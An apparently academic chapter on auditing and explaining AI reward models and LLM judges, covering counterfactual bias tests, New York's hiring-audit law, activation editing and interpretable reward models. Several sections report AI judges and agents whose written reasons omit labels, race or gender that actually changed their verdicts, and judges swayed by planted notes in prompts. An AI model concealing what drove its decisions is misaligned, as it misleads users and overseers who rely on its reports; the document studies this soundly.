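Users can learn less from a record about the risk of error. The developer of the hospital risk score could have documented that the score predicted spending, and a reader who knew about unequal access to care might have suspected a problem. But Obermeyer and colleagues needed medical records to show that black patients cost less than equally ill white patients. A developer can also document how it weighted misses against false alarms, and even the error rates for each group, but users can't detect errors in the recorded labels from those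 rates.

A truthful record can give false reassurance about priorities that nobody chose. The newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested preferred a correct solution less often once it was padded. Their developers could truthfully have written that they had curated their data to stop the models from favouring long answers. That is a sensible aim, and a user who read about it would probably trust the models more, without learning of this effect. Values inherited from a base model can also go unrecorded.

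Selbst and Barocas's proposal is still useful in these cases, because a tester who knew about the curation would have good reason to check whether it had gone too far. Records also help people trace the cause of a known harmful effect. Without published records from Jigsaw, researchers could not explain why Perspective wrongly flagged so much African American English.

The EU's requirement to describe "foreseeable unintended outcomes" covers more than the developer's reasons, but it excludes the effects that are hardest to anticipate. Kroll argued in 2018 that people can hold software to account by checking its behavior against clear criteria, however complex its inner workings are. A developer can add the results of such checks to a model card, but someone must first identify the right thing to measure.

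## Auditing the scores

An auditor can give a tool chosen inputs and record its scores to look for effects that the developer never noticed. This requires no access to the tool's training data or internal workings. Exhaustive token search and the label-swapping experiment with Claude Code both worked this way. The auditor can establish how much a change in the input changes the score, and how closely the scores match an outside standard. The scores cannot show why the developer made a choice, or whether a difference between two groups is acceptable.

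### A counterfactual test with numbers

Suppose an app maker uses the health scorer to check each chatbot answer before a patient sees it. If the answer scores below 0.6, the patient has to wait for a nurse. An auditor wants to know whether the patient's name affects the outcome. She takes 500 questions with their answers and makes two versions of each, identical except that the patient signs as Emily in one and as Lakisha, a name more common among black Americans, in the other. The results below are invented.

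| | Passes with "Lakisha" | Fails with "Lakisha" |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with "Emily" | 372 | 28 |
| Fails with "Emily" | 12 | 88 |

The answers pass 80.0% of the time for Emily and 76.8% of the time for Lakisha, a difference of 3.2 percentage points. If b and c are the numbers of verdicts that changed in each direction (28 and 12) and n is the number of pairs, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

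(b − c) ÷ n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n.

This gives 3.2 ± 2.5 points, or from 0.7 to 5.7.

The evidence that the name affected the verdicts is the uneven split, 28 to 12, among the 40 that changed. If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about one test in 60. The total number of changes is weak evidence, because 40 is 8% of the pairs, and Hisada and colleagues saw 7.3% of verdicts flip when they graded identical answers twice.

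If the changes had split 21 to 19, the difference would be 0.4 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 2.9. The auditor could truthfully report that she had found no bias, but the data would still be consistent with a penalty of almost three points, which would make 290 more patients wait for every 10,000 questions. To narrow the margin to one point either way, she would need about 3,100 pairs.

Even a precise null result would apply only to these names, these questions and this threshold. If the name Lakisha lowered scores on questions about pain and raised them on questions about pregnancy, the two effects could cancel out. A score could also fall from 0.9 to 0.7 without changing the verdict, which would matter to a company that trained a chatbot on the scores. Few features are as easy to swap as a name. When Mire and colleagues machine-translated texts into African American Language, the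 translation probably also made them less natural.

### Whose opinions reward models share

The name test compares a tool's scores only with each other. To find out whose views the scores resemble, an auditor must compare them with people's own answers. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) compares the scores of seven open reward models with the answers of 60 social groups to 493 questions from Pew Research surveys in the United States.

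Yang gave each reward model a question with each possible answer in turn, and converted the scores r into a distribution of opinion:

share for answer a = e^(r(a)) ÷ (sum of e^r over all the answers).

Where the answers form a scale, the alignment between a reward model and a group is the average over all questions of

1 − W ÷ (N − 1).

Here N is the number of possible answers, and W, the Wasserstein distance, is how far opinion has to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the reward model's shares for three answers are 50%, 30% and 20%, and the group's are 20%, 30% and 50%. Moving 30% of opinion two steps makes the two distributions equal, so W is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and the alignment is 0.7.

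How closely a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on the model. On PRISM, which Yang also used, alignment with all participants ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But the order of survey groups by alignment was fairly similar across the seven models (average rank correlation 0.67), which came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. The order was much more consistent for income groups (0.91) than for education groups (0.42), so the finding about education is less secure.

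These reward models may align with Southern opinions without favouring them. A model that gives every answer nearly the same score has a nearly flat distribution, which will resemble whichever groups are most evenly divided. With three answers, a perfectly flat distribution has an alignment of 0.97 with a group split 30–40–30 and 0.65 with a group split 80–10–10. An auditor could investigate this by checking whether the models' top-scoring answers are also the ones most Southerners chose.

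Yang also tried to steer the reward models by describing a group in the prompt. The descriptions had little effect, and most models matched the groups better without them, so a company can't rely on a prompt to adapt a reward model to its customers. The study is limited evidence about current products because Yang gathered most of the data in 2024 and did not train chatbots on the reward models.

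### What programmers and judges reward

Survey answers also differ from the judgements people make when they use a tool. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) used choices that programmers had made between two pieces of AI-written code. It tested 13 judges on about 500 pairs in each of three settings: automatic completion, edits on request, and chat.

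The researchers showed the judges each pair in both orders, which is a counterfactual test because only the order changes. Order can't affect the two reward models among the judges, but the other judges often reversed their verdicts. Atla Selene 1 Mini, a model trained specifically to judge, agreed with the programmer on 63.8% of the chat pairs where its verdict was consistent, but on only 19.0% of all chat pairs. Reversals evidently count as errors in the overall figure, which implies that this judge gave a valid and consistent verdict on only about 30% of the pairs.

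When its verdicts were consistent, the best judge agreed with programmers 68.1% of the time on completions, 56.1% on edits and 67.4% on chat. Guessing would give 50%. Programmers also disagree with each other. On samples of 30 pairs, the majority of a group of annotators agreed with the original programmer 83.3% of the time on completions, 66.7% on edits and 70.0% on chat. For chat, the best judge may therefore predict a programmer's choice nearly as well as other people do, at least when its verdict is consistent.

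To explain the disagreements, the researchers took criteria such as clarity and error handling from human annotators and from a language model that had read the pairs. A language model then recorded which response better met each criterion. The researchers fitted separate regressions to the programmers' choices and to each judge's, much as Movva and colleagues did with preference data. Subtracting a criterion's weight for programmers from its weight for a judge shows whether it matters more or less in the judge's choices than in the programmers'.

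Across the judges, eight criteria showed significant gaps with the programmers. In chat, judges gave more credit than programmers did for explanations and less for details specific to the user's problem. In completions, they gave more weight than programmers did to working logic and less to explicitness. For example, one programmer chose a completion that spelled out the starting case of a calculation, while five of the eight judges with consistent verdicts chose a more minimal one.

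Such a gap does not prove that the judge is wrong. The programmer may know about team conventions that are missing from the judge's input, but may also overlook a bug. A company that cares most about working code could reasonably prefer the judge's weights.

### Searching for biases nobody specified

An auditor who works from a list of criteria can miss a bias that isn't on it. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, automated the search for such biases. Their method needs pairs of right and wrong answers and a strong language model, which they call the teacher. It begins with seven known biases, such as a preference for long answers, and repeats four steps up to four times:

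1. The teacher rewrites each wrong answer to appeal to a known bias while keeping it wrong.
2. The judge under test chooses between the right answer and the rewritten one, and explains its choice.
3. When the judge has chosen wrongly, the researchers' program asks it to explain further. The teacher reads the explanations and names any new biases it finds in them.
4. The teacher rewrites the wrong answers in a separate test set to appeal to each new bias. If the judge then makes more errors than it did on the original answers, the bias joins the list.

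The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models. The biases included overvaluing new or unusual information and preferring answers that repeat the source word for word. The rewritten answers raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average.

The method probably overcounts biases. It treats any rise in errors as confirmation, but a rewrite with no real effect would raise the error rate by chance about half the time. The teacher might also make a wrong answer more convincing in a way unrelated to the bias being tested, and the method would attribute the resulting errors to that bias.

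Length may also explain much of the effect. In a check on another dataset, a Llama judge made errors on 24.9% of the original pairs, 46.4% of the rewritten ones, and 27.9% after the researchers cut the rewritten answers to about their original length. Lai and colleagues take the remaining rise as evidence of biases other than length. But shortening an answer also removes content, so the check can't cleanly separate the effect of length from that of content. This makes the method better at suggesting biases than at confirming them, and an auditor could test each suggested bias on a larger sample with a confidence interval.

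The researchers also used ten of the biases to build a harder test for judges, keeping only pairs that another model got wrong in both orders. On the resulting 1,178 pairs, four of five leading models did no better than guessing, and GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time. The results show that different models can choose the same wrong answers, but because of how the pairs were selected, they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

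### When models audit models

Mittal and colleagues used a language model to apply their criteria, and Lai and colleagues used one to name the biases. This makes large audits affordable, but the auditing model may have the same fault as the model it tests.

Agreement among several judges does not rule out shared errors. Suppose three judges each give the wrong yes-or-no verdict on 20% of answers. If their errors are independent, they are unanimous on 52% of the answers, and only 1.5% of those unanimous verdicts are wrong. If they all make the same errors, they are unanimous on every answer, and 20% of the verdicts are wrong. Anyone who measured only agreement would think the judges with shared errors were more reliable.

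*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports a possible example. Twenty-five models rated themselves on 300 items about behaviour such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers. They then answered 20 everyday prompts five times each. Three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, rated the 2,500 answers, though none rated its own company's models. A group of 151 people also rated a sample of 300 answers.

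One of the five traits was responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user. The judges' ratings of it correlated at 0.59 with people's ratings and at 0.53 with the models' self-descriptions. People's ratings correlated with the self-descriptions at only 0.18. A researcher who checked the self-descriptions only against the judges' ratings would have thought the models described themselves fairly accurately. Differences in length and formatting did not explain the pattern.

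Contreras calls this result suggestive. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04) without correction for multiple tests, and the other four traits did not clearly show the same pattern. The study has stronger evidence that judges share a bias about length. Their ratings of over-elaboration followed a model's word count much more closely (0.87) than people's ratings did (0.44). Adding another judge with the same bias would not correct this.

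A comparison with human ratings can reveal a shared bias at little cost. The 151 raters earned $2.50 a session, less than $400 in total. But individual raters often disagreed, so Contreras had to average many ratings for each model, typically 37.

### New York City's hiring-tool rule

Researchers did these audits voluntarily, but some employers are legally required to commission audits. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers "automated employment decision tools" and took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An independent auditor must check a tool each year for differences by race and sex. The employer must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

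*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains the main measure, the impact ratio, with an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The women's impact ratio is their rate divided by the highest group's rate, or 0.8. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. New York's law sets no minimum ratio, although other discrimination laws still apply.

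An impact ratio can easily miss unequal treatment. In the name test, Lakisha's pass rate was 96% of Emily's, well above four-fifths, even though the scorer treated identical questions differently. A good ratio also doesn't show that a tool is useful, since a tool that picked applicants at random would get a ratio close to 1. When real data are scarce, the law lets auditors use "test data", and Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used a random-number function to generate applicants' scores.

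For tools that score applicants, the law requires auditors to count how many people in each group score above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do. The impact ratio is then 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants and 16 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which applies only if an employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they do this, so two could use the same tool and only one need an audit. The study calls it "null compliance" when outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit breaks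 the law.

By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Just over half of the audits (53%) included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In 83%, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. If x applicants are of unknown sex, the true selection rate for women lies between

selected women ÷ (women who applied + x) and (selected women + x) ÷ (women who applied + x).

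With 20 unknown applicants in the earlier example, the women's rate could be from 0.33 to 0.5, so their impact ratio could be from 0.67 to 1. By this calculation, 70% of the ratios in audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants could have been below 0.8. That share falls to 28% if the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest.

The New York State Comptroller examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*), and called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 report (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible breaches in a review of 32 companies, while the department had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local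 Law 144 Explained*, 2026). Enforcement may become stricter, as WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the department had a new commissioner, more money and more staff. It advised companies to list the hiring tools they use.

### Who gets access, who pays and who chooses the metric

The employer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer can hire someone else the following year. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that said tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants, and they found no published audit in which it had reported a failure. The auditor may have been lenient, or employers may have kept unfavourable audits to themselves.

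Employers also have a financial reason not to look for bias. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination case based on a published audit could cost an employer much more.

Most employers lease their tools, so they and their auditors usually can't access the model or its training data. The city can regulate local employers but not developers based elsewhere. An auditor may pool data from several employers, so a company's published audit might include few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that future laws could let auditors run any test through a secure connection that keeps the model's parameters secret. An auditor could then swap the names on applications to see whether the scores change. To trace a disparity back to the choice of target, as Obermeyer and colleagues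 did with the hospital score, the auditor would also need records of what later happened to the people scored.

The city chose the metric, but others influenced the choice. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that links industry lobbying to the law's neglect of disability, pregnancy and age. An employer could therefore comply fully and still not discover the kind of harm alleged in the Workday case, where gaps in employment history might count against people who had been ill.

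### Values and effects that audits leave out

Even if the city added disability and age, the audits would still cover only bias. Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* that audits neglect other values in AI ethics guidelines, mainly because those values are hard to quantify. One is contestability, the ability to challenge a decision. A hiring tool could have perfect impact ratios and still reject an applicant because of a wrong date that she has no chance to correct. New York's law entitles her to a notice, but the employer doesn't have to offer a human review unless another law requires it.

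Yurrita and colleagues arrange values in a circle, with related values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. Privacy is next to security and opposite explainability. They break each value down into criteria that people can check by measuring something, examining a procedure or looking at what the system shows its users. The framework makes conflicts between criteria easier to see but doesn't settle them, so the researchers want people beyond the technical team to help decide. An applicant might accept a less accurate tool if it let them correct mistakes, whereas an employer might not.

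Prospective value transparency requires forecasting a tool's effects, but the difficulty of measuring some values also limits how accurate those forecasts can be. In the name test, the auditor could tell the app maker that for every 10,000 questions, about 70 to 570 more patients like Lakisha would wait for a nurse. Whether this harms them depends on how long they wait and whether the nurse gives better advice than the chatbot, but the scorer's inputs and outputs don't include either of these. The app maker also can't determine from the estimate how large a difference is acceptable.

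A forecast can also become outdated. If the app maker raises the threshold to 0.8, or the developer changes the base model, the auditor has to repeat the test. Patients may also adapt, perhaps by leaving out their names once they learn that names affect the wait. The developer can best retest the scorer, but only the app maker can see how patients behave and how long they wait, so neither could keep the forecast accurate alone.

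## Judges' stated reasons and their internal workings

An audit can show that a label changes an LLM judge's score, but not how. A user can ask the judge to explain its verdict, and someone with access to the model can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Both methods are meant to provide epistemic transparency by revealing the grounds for a score.

### Reasons that leave out the label

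In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges' written reasons mention something that changed their verdicts. They gave six judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short creative texts. They added invented labels to each pair, for example dating one text to 1950 and the other to 2025. Each judge had to pick the better text and give a brief reason, then do so again with the labels swapped.

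The verdict shift is the difference in how often a judge picks the first text under the two labellings. If it picks that text 80% of the time with the "new" label and 50% with the "old" one, the shift is 30 percentage points. The cue acknowledgement rate is the share of written reasons that mention the label.

| Judge | Label | Texts | Verdict shift (points) | Reasons mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
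| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Creative | 71 towards new | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Date | Factual | 30 towards new | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Factual | 32 towards new | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Creative | 29 towards new | 5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Human or language model | Creative | 45 towards human | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author | Creative | 74 towards educated | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black or white author | Factual | 3 towards white | 46% |

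Nothing in Claude 3 Haiku's reasons showed that the date often decided which story won. Qwen mentioned the date in most of its reasons for factual answers but in very few of its reasons for stories, although the shift was about the same size for both. Across all the judges and labels, the average shift was larger for creative texts than for factual ones (23 points against 18), but the judges mentioned the labels less often (2% against 10%).

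One possible explanation is that models mention a label when it sounds like a respectable reason. For example, a date of 1950 is a reason to mark down an answer about science, which may well be out of date, but not a story.

In the last row, by contrast, Qwen often mentioned the author's ethnicity, but the label made almost no difference to its choices. A mention is therefore not good evidence of influence either.

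The judges had room for only a short reason, so some omissions may reflect brevity. With 100 pairs, small shifts such as GPT-4o's 6-point preference for factual answers with the "human" label could also be due to chance. Neither brevity nor chance explains a 71-point shift that appears in none of the reasons.

Because nobody can compare a judge's explanation directly with its real reasons, *Faithful or Fabricated?* proposes a substitute called cue invariance. A judge passes if changing an irrelevant label changes neither its verdict nor its explanation. Cue invariance is easier to test than honesty but weaker, because a judge could ignore every label and still invent its reasons for preferring one text to another.

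Newer models have replaced all six judges in the study by Marioriyad and colleagues. *Grounded but Not Immune* (November 2026) tested judges that work as agents and found that a note in the prompt could still sway them. A note stating that a fault was present moved verdicts far more than a note asking the judge to check for one. The effect was largest when the note cited an expert in the field, and it grew as the wording went from "might" to "definitely". On four of five datasets, notes claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming success.

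Those results concern judges' verdicts, and the best evidence about newer judges' explanations is the grading experiment by Betley and colleagues. In that experiment, agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 never told the user that company labels had influenced their choices.

### Hiring decisions that prompts did not fix

In hiring, an influence that a model leaves out of its stated reasons can keep someone from getting an interview. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real résumés from IT workers and changed the names to suggest a black or white, male or female applicant. The models had to decide whether to offer each applicant an interview. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring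 principles.

With a simple prompt, the warnings made interview rates nearly equal across groups. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points then appeared. For Mistral Small 24B, an open model, the gap between black and white applicants grew from 2 points to 11.

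Wherever bias appeared, it favoured black over white applicants and women over men. The researchers suspected that Meta's culture description, which praised diversity, caused this. They removed the passages about diversity, but the gap stayed about the same.

Asking for reasoning before the decision did not reliably remove the bias. It removed the racial gap in three commercial models when the prompt described Meta, but a gap returned when the prompt also included the top-10% rule. The reasoning did not reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

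The researchers then edited the activations of four open models. They ran each model on artificial examples that differed in race, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, a list of numbers describing how the activations change when the apparent race changes. If u is this direction, scaled to length 1, the edit replaces an activation v with

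v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v·u measures how far v lies along the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. Suppose the averages for black and white applicants lie at 4 and 2, so b is 3. A résumé at 4.5 moves to 3, and so does one at 1.8. The rest of the activation stays the same. The researchers did this for race and gender in every layer of the model.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the résumé indicated race only by mentioning a college. Without the edit, the models favoured members of alumni groups from Howard and Morehouse, two historically black colleges, over members of groups from Georgetown and Emory. The researchers had found the direction without using any college names, so this result suggests that the direction carries information about race more generally. The edit also lowered scores on a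 general knowledge test, by 0.1 points for Mistral and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B.

Changing the activations changed the decisions, which is better evidence of what caused them than any written reason. But the edit also builds in the value judgment that apparent race and gender should not affect who gets an interview. Many employers and courts would agree, though some people think a fair employer should take account of disadvantage. The study had no detailed job descriptions or records of later performance, so it cannot show whether the edited models chose better employees.

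### Bias directions in a judge

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used similar methods on judges that score answers from 1 to 10. They took 4,500 questions and answers and changed how the answers were presented while trying to keep their content the same. For example, adding a note that 87% of reviewers had found an answer unhelpful lowered the score Llama 3.1 8B gave it by an average of 1.56 points. A note that 92% had found it helpful also lowered the score, by about half a point.

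The researchers looked inside three open judges. Their main test had three steps:

1. They recorded the judge's activations for an answer with and without the note, and kept the cases in which the note had clearly changed the score.
2. They summarised the differences in activations as a single direction v for each type of bias.
3. They added a multiple of v to the activations for an untouched answer, and subtracted a multiple of v from the activations for an answer with the note.

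Adding the direction when there was no note reproduced the biased scores, and subtracting it when the note was present brought scores close to their original level. A random direction of the same length had at most a tenth of the effect, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the result.

The direction for a different type of bias had 40 to 50% of the effect of the matching one, but clearly more than a random direction. The directions therefore seem partly specific to a type of bias and partly shared. The shared part might be a general tendency to mark answers down.

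Xu and colleagues claim only that pushing activations along the direction is enough to change the score. The judge may normally reach a biased score through some other mechanism. A user who saw "reviewer-opinion direction: high" beside a score would therefore have reason to suspect, but not proof, that the note had caused the score.

Such a warning could still be useful. The researchers used these directions to build a predictor of whether the judge is about to mark an answer down unfairly. Given one answer that would be unfairly marked down and one that would keep its score, the predictor identified the first 82% of the time, on three sets of questions not used to build it. A language model that read only the text did so about 63% of the time. The judge in this test was a small model from 2024, and a new judge would need its own predictor.

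The researchers chose a definition of "unfairly" that treats the reviewers' opinion as irrelevant to an answer's quality. That is reasonable if the user wants an independent judgement. But if the reviewers were experts and the judge could not check the answer itself, their opinion would be evidence. The user cannot tell from the activations which view to take.

### Reward models with named parts

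A developer can build a reward model with named parts from the start, instead of searching a finished model for directions. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes one such model, ArmoRM. It has 19 heads, each of which scores a response on one quality, such as correctness, honesty or safety. The developers trained the heads on numerical ratings from several datasets. A second, smaller network sets the weight of each head based on the user's request.

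The final score is

R = g₁r₁′ + g₂r₂′ + … + g₁₉r₁₉′,

where the weights g are never negative and add up to 1, and r′ is a head's score after a correction for length. Most heads gave higher scores to wordier responses, so the developers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity head's score from each head's score. They chose the multiples so that, on a reference dataset, the corrected scores no longer correlated with verbosity.

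Suppose a patient asks about a dose, and only three heads have any weight. Reply A is cautious but leaves out some facts, and reply B is more accurate but leaves out a warning.

| | Correctness | Safety | Helpfulness | Score with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Score with weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Reply B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

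With ArmoRM, a user can see that the choice between the replies depends on how much weight safety gets relative to correctness, whereas an ordinary reward model would show only the final scores. But the second network learned these weights from ten collections of preferences, and no person set them, so a user can read the weights without learning whether anyone would defend them.

The names also hide whose judgement each head has learned. ArmoRM has two heads for helpfulness, one trained on ratings from 200 annotators in the United States and the other on ratings from GPT-4. Wang and colleagues kept them separate because the raters had followed different rubrics. A summary showing only "helpfulness: 0.8" would hide this difference.

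Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoided the need for separate ratings. Their reward model, SARM, passes its activations through a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used to find features in preference data. The score is then

R = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … ,

where z is the strength of a feature in the response and w is the weight that training gave it. The largest version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any one response.

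After training, GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature based on texts that activated it. A feature described as harmful or illegal advice has a negative weight, so it lowers the score, while one described as ethical considerations has a positive weight.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the weight of the feature most closely associated with safety. Scores rose for safe responses to dangerous requests and stayed largely the same for other responses. They changed only this feature and did not train a chatbot on the altered scores. But the result shows that a developer can change one preference without retraining the whole model, if someone has identified the right feature.

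Making these two models readable did not make them less accurate. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built from. On the newer RewardBench 2, SARM's largest version scored 73.6, slightly above GPT-4.1 at 72.3, though its two smaller versions scored only 62.5 and 64.2. Developers have since released stronger models of both kinds, but these results suggest that a reward model can work well without being opaque.

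### What the name of a component proves

Wang and colleagues tested ArmoRM's final score, which could be accurate even if some of the heads did not measure what their names suggest. An independent auditor later tested each head separately, checking how often it gave the higher score to the response people had chosen. To pass, a head had to do this on at least 65% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

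| Dataset | Heads that passed, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (800 pairs) | 1 |
| RewardBench (2,985 pairs) | 17 |
| HelpSteer2 (799 pairs) | 18 |

The result for HH-RLHF looks worse than it is. At least three more heads did better than chance, with 57% to 61% correct, but missed the threshold. More importantly, a head can measure its quality well and still fail this test. The verbosity head agreed with the annotators on only 39% of pairs, but an accurate verbosity head should do that if the annotators preferred shorter responses. HH-RLHF also mixes choices made for helpfulness with choices made for harmlessness, and annotators usually reject the more helpful answer to a dangerous request.

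A fairer way to test whether a head's name fits is to use pairs of responses that differ mainly in the named quality. The auditor built such pairs from HelpSteer2, whose annotators rated each response separately on five qualities. The verbosity head identified the wordier response 95% of the time, and the complexity head identified the more complex one 86% of the time, though on only 35 pairs. The test was not fully independent, because HelpSteer2 is the successor to a dataset that Wang and colleagues used to train these heads.

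The helpfulness head did less well. It was right on 67% of pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, while four other heads, including one that the auditor called "safety", were right on 71% or 72%. With about 200 pairs, these differences could be due to chance, but they give no sign that the head measures helpfulness in particular. Across responses in general, the helpfulness and correctness scores were almost perfectly correlated (0.94), so a user who saw both rise would have learned little more than from one of them.

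The auditor probably attached the wrong names to some of the heads. The audit reports results for heads called "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness", but Wang and colleagues list no heads with these names. The mislabelling doesn't affect the counts in the table, which cover all 19 heads, but it makes the results for "safety" hard to trust. The mistake was not obvious from the numbers.

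SARM's labels can be wrong in a subtler way, because GPT-4o wrote them from examples. The examples for the feature labeled as ethical considerations include advice never to ask for sensitive information by email, which fits the label, but also a stock closing line inviting the user to ask more questions. A developer who increased this feature's weight to reward ethical answers might partly be rewarding polite endings. The feature labeled as derogatory and offensive also responded to a mild joke about beer and sausages.

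Even a well-chosen name does not show how much a component matters. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared two ways of measuring this in ArmoRM and a Skywork reward model, each of which has 64 main components. The first, which Nadaf calls attribution, is to calculate exactly how much each component adds to the final score. This is possible because the score is a weighted sum of activations. The second is to replace a component's activations with those from the rejected response, run the rest of the model and see how far the score changes.

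Nadaf found that the two measures ranked the components differently. The average correlation between the rankings was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM, where 1 would mean the same order. In one case where Skywork compared two responses, a component in the last layer added the most to the score (5.6 points), but replacing late components made almost no difference. Replacing a component in the first layer changed the score by 30 points.

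Everything later in the network depends on the first layer, while other parts can make up for a missing late component. A large effect from replacing an early component therefore doesn't show that the model's values are located there, since that component may just help the model read the text. Nadaf ran this comparison on only one pair of responses for each of three qualities per model, which is enough to show that attribution can mislead, but not how often.

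Nadaf's tests of named directions give another reason for caution. Adding either a "confidence" or a "hedging" direction to Skywork's activations raised the score, though the two should be near opposites. Fein and colleagues had found that a similar Skywork model became much less accurate when correct answers included a hedge. The "hedging" direction may contain something besides hedging, such as a polite or careful style that the example texts shared.

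A component's name is best treated as a hypothesis about what the component responds to. Comparing its responses to pairs of texts that differ only in the named quality can test that hypothesis, and changing the component shows whether it affects the score. Neither test shows that the quality should count as much as it does.

### Translating a reward model into a rubric

Most users would find a page of criteria easier to use than a list of features. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI uses to produce such a page. A language model writes many candidate rubrics, and an LLM judge uses each one to choose between pairs of responses. Training then favours the rubrics that lead the judge to choose the responses the reward model scores higher. The method needs only the reward model's scores, not its activations.

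The researchers applied it to two reward models. One had learned from people similar to ChatGPT's ordinary users, and the other from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The rubric for the first put relevance and concrete results above accuracy. According to that rubric, usable content was "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies", and the reward model seemed to favour confident answers that accepted the user's premise. The rubric for the experts' model put more weight on following instructions exactly and not making things up. The two groups had also seen different requests and responses, so the contrast does not reflect values alone.

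A third reward model, for the appearance of web pages, preferred a page with a better layout even though its buttons were broken. The reason given in its rubric was that content, layout and typography counted for more than whether the page worked.

These descriptions are far easier to understand than 192 features, and a manager could object to them without technical knowledge. But they are approximate. A judge using the best rubrics agreed with the ordinary users' reward model on about 76% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A rubric could also match the reward model's choices for different reasons. If long answers in the data were usually more concrete, a reward model that favoured length and a rubric that favoured concreteness would often agree.

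Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that one rubric may be too coarse for varied requests. They also don't know whether removing an unwanted criterion from a rubric and training a chatbot on the edited rubric would reliably remove the corresponding behaviour.

### From the basis of a score to its effects

The philosopher Rune Nyrup argues that explanation tools can show the basis of a score but not the effects of relying on it. The hospital score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied supports his argument. A perfect explanation of one patient's score would list the diagnoses and past treatments that made high spending likely. A doctor could agree with every item and still not learn that black patients with the same score were sicker than white ones, because the model does not use that fact to calculate the score.

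A judge's explanation can omit a factor that changed its decision. The judges that Marioriyad and colleagues tested often left out a label that had changed their verdicts, and Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning never mentioned the race or gender that had changed its hiring decisions. A user who relies on these explanations could be wrong about the basis of a score as well as its effects.

In another respect, it may understate how much explanations help someone who already knows the setting. A reader who sees that a reward model scores concrete answers above accurate ones can predict that a chatbot trained on it will make more confident mistakes. A Japanese physician who sees that an answer lost nine points for omitting a Brazilian ambulance number can predict that the scorer will mark down good local advice. Both predictions rely on knowledge that the explanation doesn't contain, and both need testing.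 How many patients would receive worse advice depends on which chatbots hospitals buy and how patients use them.

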